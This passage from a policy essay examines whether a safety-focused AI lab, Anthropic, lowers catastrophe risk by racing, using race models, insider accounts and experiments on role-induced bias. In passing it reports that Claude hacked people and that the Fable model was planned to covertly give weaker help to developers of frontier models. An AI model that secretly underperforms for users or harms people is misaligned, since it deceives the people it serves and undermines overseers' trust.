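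Such a plan needs a long enough lead, and CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month. Amodei has written that the company had a lead of several months with Mythos early in 2026. Both could be right, since he was describing the past and CA23 is about the last stage of the race. But a month is very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. This version of the fourth premise requires the lab to be well ahead, not just at the frontier, and it won't be well ahead in a close race.

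### The break-even point

Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if the rival leads and 10% if our lab leads, and that taking part gives our lab a 50% chance of leading. If we stay out, the rival leads and the risk is 20%. If we take part, the risk is the average of the two, 15%. With these numbers, taking part lowers the risk only if the extra competition adds less than five percentage points to both risks.

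In general, let *r* be the risk if the rival leads, *c* the risk if the careful lab leads, *q* the careful lab's chance of leading if it takes part, and *a* the risk that its participation adds whoever leads. Then

risk if the lab takes part = *q*(*c* + *a*) + (1 − *q*)(*r* + *a*) = *r* − *q*(*r* − *c*) + *a*

This is lower than *r*, the risk if the lab stays out, only when

*a* < *q*(*r* − *c*)

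The added risk must stay below the chance of leading times the difference in risk, *r* − *c*. People debating the mission rationale tend to focus on that difference, or how much more careful one lab is, but the chance of leading matters just as much. In this example, the limit on added risk is only one percentage point for a lab with a one-in-ten chance of leading. The limit is the same for a lab with an even chance of leading whose rival is nearly as careful, with a risk of 12% against its own 10%.

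The race to the top improves the lab's position. Suppose its good example lowers the risk by *b* points whenever the rival leads. The condition becomes

*a* < *q*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*b*

If *b* is four points, the allowance in the first example rises from five points to seven. This is probably the best form of the argument, because even a lab that will never lead can justify taking part if the example it sets reduces the risk by more than its competition adds.

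So far the comparison has been with doing nothing, but talented people who stayed out of the race would presumably do something. Nate Soares's critique, posted as So8res, is most useful here. He demands that anyone who builds superintelligence do everything possible to change the circumstances, which in effect means looking for a better alternative than racing or doing nothing. If the same people could lower the risk by three points by campaigning for a halt from outside, the five-point allowance would fall to two. A lab can answer that its staff also campaign, and that governments listen to them more because of where they work. If so, only the extra good they would do from outside counts against the lab.

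Soares doubts that Anthropic's leaders are campaigning the way people with their stated beliefs should. He cites a September 2026 interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, insisting that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected that claim almost immediately. One evasive answer doesn't prove much, and Amodei has since published proposals for legislation to pace frontier AI development. Still, if a lab cites its influence to justify the danger it adds, it is fair to check how the lab uses that influence.

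The number *a* is the hardest to estimate. Part of it comes from having less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a toy model from Carlsmith in which an actor has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and a "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Development is safe while the safety range is above the capability frontier. If racing makes labs replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work, so they finish less safety research before AI reaches any given level of capability. The other part of *a* comes from labs cutting their precautions to keep up.

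### How a race can make careful teams careless

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that second effect. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

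A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At zero enmity, the team doesn't care who succeeds. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each time it wins in a rival's place, it gets an AI worth *s* to it on average instead of one worth *s*(1 − *e*), a gain of *se*. So the expected benefit of the cut is ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those victories are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The team has no reason to cut further, or to restore what it cut, when the benefit equals the cost:

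*s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

Enmity raises the benefit of cutting and leaves the cost alone, which is why it lowers safety. A team with no enmity gains nothing by beating an equally safe rival, so it takes no risks to do so. A team with a lot of enmity will accept a more dangerous AI for a better chance that the AI is its own. Setting μ at 1 gives these chances of disaster:

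| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A third team adds 17 percentage points of risk when enmity is 1, 33 points when it is 0.5 and nothing when it is 0.25. These figures aren't forecasts, and a higher μ, which makes skill count for more than corner-cutting, would lower them. But they suggest that the harm from one more competitor can easily exceed an allowance of five points and depends heavily on the enmity between competitors.

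When every team knows every other team's capability, the size of the lead decides how safe the winner is. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. That isn't worth it as long as the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. This fits CA23's worry about short leads. (Knowledge turns out to be dangerous in the model. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once teams learn their own capabilities, and is also 67% if they know everyone's.)

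A principled lab might keep its safety high whatever its rivals did, but in the model it would then win less often. If one of two teams keeps its safety 0.2 above the other's, with μ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%. In the break-even example, its allowance would drop from 5 points to 3.2. The more careful a lab is, the more it needs some other advantage, such as better researchers, to keep its chance of leading.

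The model also bears on the mission rationale. Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create a dictatorship is what the model calls enmity, because it concerns what a rival would do with AI that works. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the separate belief that a rival is careless, but it is easy to add. If a team expects its own safety to be *s* and its rival's to be *t*, and its enmity towards that rival is *e*, it gains *s* − *t*(1 − *e*) by winning instead of the rival. With safety levels of 0.8 and 0.5 and no enmity, the gain is 0.3, the same as from an enmity of 0.375 towards a rival whose safety is also 0.8.

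So a team that has no ill will toward a rival, but thinks it careless, also has a reason to cut corners. Mistrust alone wouldn't push the team's safety below the level it expects from the rival. But it may underestimate how safe the rival is, and the rival may be making the same mistake about it. Two fairly careful labs could each become less careful because each was sure the other was worse.

The argument rests on strong assumptions: there is a single race, the winner takes everything, the teams can't make agreements, no government intervenes, and every team feels the same enmity towards the others. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also assumes that a disaster hurts all the competitors equally. The most doubtful assumption may be that safety always slows a team down. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts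 in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, so caution, or at least a reputation for it, can attract customers. But Amodei says rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Safety probably helps labs in some markets, and the model applies only to those where it puts them at a disadvantage.

A later model makes the picture darker. It is natural to hope that a big enough danger would scare everyone into stopping. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't once a race is under way. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 to a lab, and that whoever deploys the AI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every lab 100. The lab that deploys first can expect 10 − 20 = −10. A lab that waits while its rival deploys can expect −20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but going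 first is still better by 10. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, the figures become −190 and −200, and going first is still better by 10. The catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. (The numbers are only an illustration; Tan's model also lets the players choose when to deploy.)

The mission rationale makes this worse. If a lab believes it would cut the chance of catastrophe to 10%, the danger no longer cancels out in its calculation. It thinks going first is better by 20 when a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and by 110 when it counts as a loss of 1,000. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more urgent going first seems. That conclusion is correct if the lab is right about its own safety, but if it is wrong, its fear of a catastrophe has made it race harder towards one.

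Tan also describes a more hopeful 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can sustain cooperation if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Their players decide whether to start racing, while Tan's are already racing and assume the rival will accelerate. It isn't obvious which model describes the labs better. In 2026, Anthropic held Mythos back for months and delayed its next big training run at the end of November, and OpenAI paused some work in August. Tan's players would hardly do that. Perhaps Tan's model overstates the value of coming first by giving the second mover almost nothing, or perhaps the people in charge of the labs are less single-minded than its players.

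### Has Anthropic pulled its rivals up?

The best evidence for a race to the top is that other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, OpenAI three months later and Google DeepMind eight months later. The timing is consistent with imitation, but also with other explanations, since the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. CA23, who isn't trying to flatter Anthropic, thinks the company has "probably" caused some improvements in its competitors' safety practices that wouldn't have happened otherwise. A published framework counts towards *b* only if it makes a rival's models less dangerous.

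Amodei made the fullest case for Anthropic's record in his October 2026 reply to Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had been unimpressed by Anthropic's response to a row over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. He listed nine things, set out by Mowshowitz, that made him doubt what sort of company it was. Four were about growth: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research inside the company. Two were changes to its safety policies. The other three were the remark about second place, a letter to Congress, and the draft bill itself, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. In the letter, which it later walked back, Anthropic had blamed misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked people.

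Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and came before the call to pace the frontier. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility and agreed that the company could have handled the other three better. Then he gave nine items of his own, all from the past year, that he said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. They included:

- a key role in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law, when AI regulation was politically risky to support;
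- strict safeguards against biological misuse;
- holding Mythos back from general release between February and June, while the company strengthened its cyber safeguards;
- the dispute with the Defense Department;
- support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The remaining items were a policy essay and the company's long safety reports.

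Some of the sacrifices are easy to believe. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos before June, and Amodei thinks the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody outside Anthropic can check how long that lead was, but a company that sells access to models plainly loses money when it withholds its best one. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a substantial amount by taking these steps and doesn't suspect hidden schemes, though he thinks it had to take several of them for other legitimate reasons.

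Anthropic's sacrifices are good evidence that it means what it says. They are weaker evidence that it makes the world safer, because a lab can make real sacrifices and still add more risk than it removes. They also don't show that rivals followed its example. Amodei himself says some rivals did the opposite on biological safeguards and used Anthropic's caution to win customers. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was withdrawing its support for export controls while Anthropic kept up its own.

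SB 53 is a better example, because a law applies to rivals whether or not they admire Anthropic. Its requirements and the companies it covers are on record, but nobody can observe whether it would have passed without Anthropic. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger bill than the one that became law and was not the one limiting it. Tegmark's complaint that AI companies have stalled regulation for years therefore fits Anthropic less well than the industry as a whole, although the leaked draft complicates its record. Mowshowitz thought that draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

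The two lists are also more closely connected than either man's use of them suggests. Amodei says that many of the things Calvin criticises follow from the race-to-the-top strategy, and he is right. The company needs the chips and the computing deals to be at the frontier, and it hopes to use that position to achieve the safety steps. Adding up each list doesn't show whether this trade-off was worthwhile.

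### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics who say that Anthropic made the race worse often mean different things. Tegmark blamed the companies collectively. He called Anthropic "the most striking" of those that gave in to the incentives because it had talked so much about safety, which accuses it of hypocrisy more than of speeding up the race. Soares objects mainly that its leaders don't act and speak as their own beliefs require. As the company prepared to go public, a coalition including the Center for AI Safety said in a statement that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). CA23 likewise says that Anthropic is racing as fast as possible. But a lab can race without making others go faster, and its racing adds to the risk in the break-even formula only if it affects other labs or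 the date when dangerous AI arrives.

Zarkesh does make the stronger claim that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers something to distil, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that can improve itself. Zarkesh adds that the company's hostile view of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation. As a former insider, Zarkesh is well placed to know what Anthropic did, but much less able to know what OpenAI or Google would have done without it. Zarkesh gives no measurements. Zarkesh also credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency.

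Parts of this can be measured. Researchers can date each advance, record which lab made it first, and test, at least roughly, how far a Chinese model learned from Claude's outputs. Companies know, and sometimes publish, how much they spend on computing power and what share of research Claude leads. None of these measurements shows the effect on rivals. That would require comparing what happened with what would have happened if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, gone back to universities, or spent five years lobbying. OpenAI might have moved more slowly because it had one fewer competitor, or faster because it kept some of its best researchers.

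Internal documents like the emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit would narrow the range, since they might show whether OpenAI or Google changed a release date or a research budget because of something Anthropic did. Until then, defenders and critics are both guessing how much Anthropic influences other labs, and they should guess consistently. If Anthropic's example was powerful enough to change OpenAI's safety policies, it was probably powerful enough to change OpenAI's release schedule too, and anyone who doubts one effect should be equally ready to doubt the other.

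## How could the belief tilt a close determination?

Suppose a lab must decide whether to release a model that may be dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. Holding the model back for more work would do 5 units of harm, through lost revenue and delayed benefits to users, whether or not the model was dangerous. If the chance of danger is *p*, releasing the model does 100*p* units of harm on average and holding it back does 5, so the lab should release it only if *p* is below 5%.

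Now add a careless rival. If waiting would also hand this rival the lead, and the world would be 20 units worse off as a result, then waiting costs 25 in all. The lab should now release the model whenever the chance of danger is below 25%. In general, the highest risk it should accept is

(cost of delay + cost of letting the rival lead) / cost of releasing a dangerous model

Someone who believes the mission rationale is entitled to argue for the higher limit when the lab makes its decision. This is a lot to ask, since the lab would accept five times as much risk as before, but the request is made openly, so a sceptic can ask who the rival is, how long its lead would last, and why the figure is 20 and not 4. Bringing up the rival does not change the chance that the model is dangerous.

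### Counting the rival twice

Suppose the lab's assessor privately puts the chance of danger at 30%. She knows that rivals are close behind and that a delay could let them get ahead, so she reports 20%. The board releases the model because 20% is below its limit of 25%, which already takes rivals into account.

By the believers' own figures, the lab should have waited, because the expected harm is 30 from releasing the model and 25 from waiting. The assessor used the argument about rivals to lower the estimate, and the board then used it again to raise the limit.

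If the assessor always reports two-thirds of what she believes, the board's 25% limit is effectively 37.5%. Anyone who openly proposed a 37.5% limit would have to argue that letting the rival lead means a loss of 32.5 units rather than 20, an argument nobody on the board has made or heard.

Her shading doesn't change the lab's decision when the answer is clear. If she believes the risk is 10%, she reports about 7% and the lab releases the model, as it should. If she believes it is 60%, she reports 40% and the lab waits. Her shading changes the outcome only when she believes the risk is between 25% and 37.5%, so a lab could have this problem for years and still get most of its decisions right.

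The shading can also come from more than one person, each of whom would feel they had done little. If the assessor lowers her 30% estimate by a tenth and her manager lowers the result by another tenth, it falls to 27% and then to 24.3%, which is under the limit.

A board that suspects shading can't easily correct for it. If it lowers its limit to compensate, it will hold back models whose risk an honest assessor puts at 20%, and give up 25 to avoid an expected loss of 20. This example is also unrealistically tidy because it has numbers. When a report describes a risk as "low" or "very low", it is much harder to tell whether the author has already allowed for the competition.

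### How it can happen without dishonesty

The assessor in the example knew her real estimate. More likely, an assessor would sincerely believe 20% by the time she wrote it down, when a neutral colleague with the same evidence would have said 30%.

Imagine that a lab gives 40 volunteers with some scientific training a difficult but harmless planning exercise that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Twenty use the new model and twenty use only a search engine. Nine succeed with the model (45%) and five without it (25%). If the model made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this wide in its favour about one time in six. The lab must decide whether the model has crossed its threshold of "significant help to people with basic training in making a biological weapon".

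Anyone who hopes the answer is no will probably look hardest at the nine successes. Say the team reads the logs and discovers that two of the nine had done similar work at university. It rightly drops them, which leaves 7 successes out of 18, or 39%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. But nobody checks the five people who succeeded without the model. If two of them had the same experience, the rate in their group should fall to 3 out of 18, or 17%, and the true gap is 22 points, wider than at the start. Every correction the team made was valid. It just didn't make the others. (Experimenters have found this habit in people judging matters far from AI.)

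The team might then sensibly repeat the trial with better-screened volunteers. This time the gap is only 5 points, the release date is ten days away, and everyone agrees that the matter is settled. Would they have agreed if the gap had been 25 points? Suppose a single run of a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and misses it 20% of the time. If the team reruns the test after every alarm, up to three runs in all, and stops at the first reassuring result, its chance of clearing a dangerous model rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming the runs are independent.

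The outcome also depends heavily on who has the burden of proof, because evidence this thin can't meet it. The team could truthfully write that the original trial found no statistically significant effect, or that the trial did not rule out the model more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The first will seem natural to someone who thinks the lab may proceed unless there is proof of danger, and the second to someone who thinks it needs proof of safety. Even if the model did raise the success rate from 25% to 45%, a trial this small would usually not find a statistically significant effect.

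The wording of the threshold also leaves room for judgment. A team may have to decide whether a rise from 25% to 45% is "significant help", whether volunteers had only "basic training" if some of them had master's degrees, and whether help with one step counts as help in "making a biological weapon". The model crosses the threshold only if all three answers are yes, so the team can clear it by reading just one of the phrases narrowly. A narrow reading may well be right, because people who write thresholds years in advance sometimes choose their words badly, but it is more suspicious if the team chose that reading after seeing the result.

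Colleagues who review the draft should catch some of this. Suppose five of them read it, and each has an even chance of noticing that nobody checked the successes in the search-engine group. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots the problem is 97%. If they all hope for the same answer and overlook the gap for the same reason, the chance is close to 50%, about the same as with one reviewer. A lab that hires people for their commitment to its mission may get excellent reviewers, but they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

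### A former employee's account

Shaya Zarkesh described something like this from his time at Anthropic in the letter to his former colleagues, dated 26 November 2026 and updated on 1 December. He joined the company in October 2024 to work on training models to operate computers, and left about three months before he wrote the letter.

He thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that this belief gives employees an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

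He cites two cases in which Anthropic's safety policies gave way to competitive pressure. The company removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and it reversed its policy on how long it keeps customers' data. He accepts that such decisions aren't easy and that a strong competitive position gives a lab real influence.

An unbiased believer would also set a high bar. If falling behind really means a loss of 20 units, the lab should demand a good reason before it risks falling behind, just as it does in the legitimate version of the example. To show that the lab had counted the argument twice, Zarkesh would need a case in which its estimate of the danger had changed too. He led a research infrastructure team and doesn't describe any particular risk finding.

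Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI. That incentive could inflate the figure of 20 for the harm of letting the rival lead. If a fair-minded observer would put that harm at only 10, the limit should be 15%, and the lab should hold back a model that its assessor honestly puts at 20%. The belief can therefore tilt the outcome even if everyone judges the model perfectly, because they may still misjudge how careless the rival is, which no trial with 40 volunteers can settle.

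Zarkesh's own example of this pessimism concerns OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and which labs guard closely. He considers the decision "a true olive branch", though he concedes that OpenAI may favour a way of pacing AI that suits its competitive position. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), Amodei then published an essay of about 4,000 words on pacing the frontier, with one approving sentence about OpenAI's measure. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that Zarkesh found this dismissive, but a short, approving sentence is thin evidence of hostility.

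In his letter, Zarkesh writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He felt less comfortable about his own work the better he thought of Anthropic's competitors. He was already questioning the company's effect on the world while he worked there. IT之家 reports that he had called its culture a "hive mind". Yet he says he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left, and that shared biases are especially hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues. If he is right, asking lab staff whether they feel biased won't reveal much.

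Zarkesh's account may be biased, because someone who has given up a job has a motive to conclude that leaving was right. He became surer that it was over months of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and he may have absorbed some of their biases. Still, he is admitting a fault of his own, which is more credible than finding one in other people. The motivated reasoning he admits to was about whether Anthropic was good for the world, so it doesn't show whether people who reason that way about their company also do so about a test result.

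He comes nearest to describing a close determination when he discusses future negotiations over a slowdown. He writes that there will be reasonable arguments against every proposed mechanism, and that Anthropic itself may find it hard to separate them from its competitive interests. The team has the same difficulty with its 40 volunteers. In both cases, there is a good argument for the convenient answer, and nobody can be sure why they find it persuasive.

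Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the precedents it has set for safety and transparency, its alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to make people aware of AI's risks. He also praises some recent sacrifices: bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run, and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He no longer thinks the case for Anthropic has to rest on a low opinion of its competitors, and he wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises his argument that a lab can't lead others by example very well if they don't trust each other. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026), which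 cites Business Insider.

Another former employee made a vaguer complaint. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who quit in February 2026, said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Such pressures could come from the mission, but they could just as easily come from deadlines or money.

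### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat helped build the first atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project for a reason that resembles the mission rationale. He feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and thought the Allies would need one to deter Hitler from using it. He explained why he left the project in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the US nuclear museum reproduces as *Rotblat Account*.

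In March 1944, over dinner at Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

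Many of the other scientists had also joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat later asked himself why they hadn't quit too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would discuss how to use the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

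The group that turned to Japan matters most here. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalls that many people changed their views about the bomb once Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war became well known. When the argument they had accepted for building it failed, they found another with the same conclusion. A lab could do the same. An employee who came to trust OpenAI might still think that Anthropic had to stay ahead of China.

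A new argument isn't necessarily a rationalisation. The war with Japan was real, and wanting it over was reasonable. Curiosity and ambition would have kept people at Los Alamos whatever they believed about Germany. The scientists who stayed were making a decision, and nobody in Rotblat's account misjudges the facts about the German bomb because he wants to keep working. The account is good evidence that a project can continue after the reason people gave for joining it has gone, but weaker evidence that believing in a project distorts findings. It is also one man's recollection after forty years, and security officials had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with colleagues when he left. Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

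### Does sincerity make it worse?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere about safety, though critics of AI labs often suspect that such talk is marketing. His *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license" to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

Two of his examples come from the release of the Fable model in June 2026. Anthropic announced that it would keep all users' data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep, because it needed the data to stop people from bypassing its safeguards. It also said it would secretly make Fable less useful to anyone building a frontier language model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack "commensurate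 safeguards". It backed down after the announcement, and Fable now openly passes such requests to a weaker model.

Both measures had a safety rationale and also helped the business. Data on how people use a model is valuable for training, and no company wants to help its competitors. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, though Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, expects that to change. He thinks the safety arguments work so well because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". He observes that what the company believes and what is good for its business keep turning out to be the same, and calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for users, often correctly.

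If Thompson is right, sincerity removes a check, because people who believe in the cause don't worry about being caught, as someone knowingly making excuses might. At a company where staff, mission and business all favor the same decision, few colleagues will object. Thompson contrasts this with OpenAI, which he thinks spent years divided over whether it was a research lab or a consumer company.

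The theory is hard to test because it can explain almost anything. Thompson treats Anthropic's decision to keep customers' data as a business move justified on safety grounds. When Anthropic later reversed the decision, Zarkesh counted that as putting business ahead of safety. Perhaps both are right, but if adopting a policy and dropping it both count against the company, they don't test the theory much. Thompson also infers Anthropic's beliefs from the outside. Anthropic said it was worried about rivals without adequate safeguards, and he takes this to mean that it thinks nobody else should build frontier language models at all. His examples are commercial policies, so he gives no case of a lab misjudging a danger. He does give a reason to doubt that good intentions protect against such misjudgments.

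### When the mission makes people stricter

The same belief can also push the other way, because someone who thinks the world needs this lab has a reason to take fewer risks with it. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do the 100 units of harm and also destroy the lab's influence over other developers, who would stop listening to a safety-focused company that had caused a disaster. If staff value that influence at 100, the total loss is 200, and the limit in the example falls from 25% to 12.5%. If the total loss is 500, the limit falls to 5%, which is what it would be without the rival.

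Such a person might overstate the danger too. If the assessor believes the risk is 20% but reports 30% out of fear for the mission, the lab accepts a loss of 25 from waiting to avoid an expected loss of 20. This error is as large as the one in the original example. A frightening result can even help the cause, since a lab that wants governments to regulate AI needs evidence that AI is dangerous. The cynics Thompson mentions suspect roughly this when they accuse Anthropic of scaremongering, and a sincere believer could exaggerate the danger without meaning to.

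Anthropic knows how much depends on its reputation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, so this doesn't show that these concerns affect anyone's work. In September 2026, PBS quoted a promise about the work itself, to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

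Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was less impressed by the same share document. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to improve AI, and he concluded that it would not slow frontier development on its own. He was too pessimistic on that point, since about a month later Anthropic delayed its next big training run without waiting for anyone else. He had written the day before that the company had a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thought it inadequate.

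Fear of discrediting the mission should make staff most careful about dangers that people would quickly trace back to the lab, such as a terrorist using Claude to make a weapon. Blame would be much harder to assign if Anthropic's models helped to speed up AI research across the industry until nobody could control the results. Staff who care about the company's reputation therefore have less reason to be strict about automated AI research, where the evidence has also been among the hardest to interpret.

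## What do experiments on auditors, experts and advocates show?

People who take a side tend to judge that the evidence favours it, even when an experimenter assigns the side at random and pays them to be accurate. Researchers have found this among law students, competitive debaters, auditors and forensic psychologists, although some repeat experiments and some versions run outside the laboratory found a much smaller effect. None of these studies tested people who assess AI models. They make a bias at AI labs more plausible, but they don't show how large it would be.

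### When chance picks the side

A lawyer who thinks her client will win may be biased, or she may have taken the case because it was strong. Experimenters rule out the second explanation by assigning sides at random. Two large groups who read the same evidence should then reach the same view on average, so if each favours its own side, at least one is biased.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a lawsuit. The economist David Autor describes the set-up in a lecture, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006). Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement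 a neutral outsider would think fair. They then had half an hour to settle, and both lost money in legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree.

Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. The others learned it only after they had read the testimony and judged what a fair settlement would be and what the judge would award. According to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares the results of several such experiments, learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides by about $26,000 on the fair settlement and about $25,500 on the judge's award. The judge had actually awarded only $30,560.

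A likely reason, according to Autor, is that people find it easier to interpret new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Staff at an AI lab resemble the pairs who learned their roles first, because they know whose model they are testing before they see any results.

The 1995 experiment had only 94 participants, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) found a smaller effect when they repeated it in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues put the bias in the participants' estimates at about half the original size. A Bayesian analysis, which measures how far the new data should shift belief between rival hypotheses, mostly favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, though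 it might be fairer to call it partly successful. Their reasons were that the results pointed the same way as the original and that the participants' self-serving view of the legal arguments fully explained the drop in settlements.

Those bargainers also stood to gain from winning, so the experiment was partly about self-interest, whereas advocates argue for somebody else. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students after moot court competitions (simulated appeals) at four American law schools. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured whichever side they had been given. They had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case by then, so the bias might have taken weeks to develop.

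Being assigned a side can bias people's judgment in less than an hour, according to Spamann (2020) in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*. He had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Most got their roles and reading in class, less than an hour before the exercise ended. Afterwards, the students anonymously predicted who would win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted a government victory, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played judges. The gap between the two sides was 30 percentage points, plus or minus 11. It was about the same in one class that had received its roles five days ahead.

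Spamann points out that a gap that wide is consistent with 70% of the students having ignored their role completely. He also prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because in earlier experiments the bias persisted after the role ended, when people no longer had any reason to want their side to win. Their side's arguments may have come to mind more easily simply because they had spent their time building that case.

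Schwardmann and colleagues ran the most realistic test, with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. Before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters about facts that would help one side. For example, when the motion regretted free movement in the European Union, they asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did their country more harm than good. Accurate answers improved the debaters' chance of winning a cash prize.

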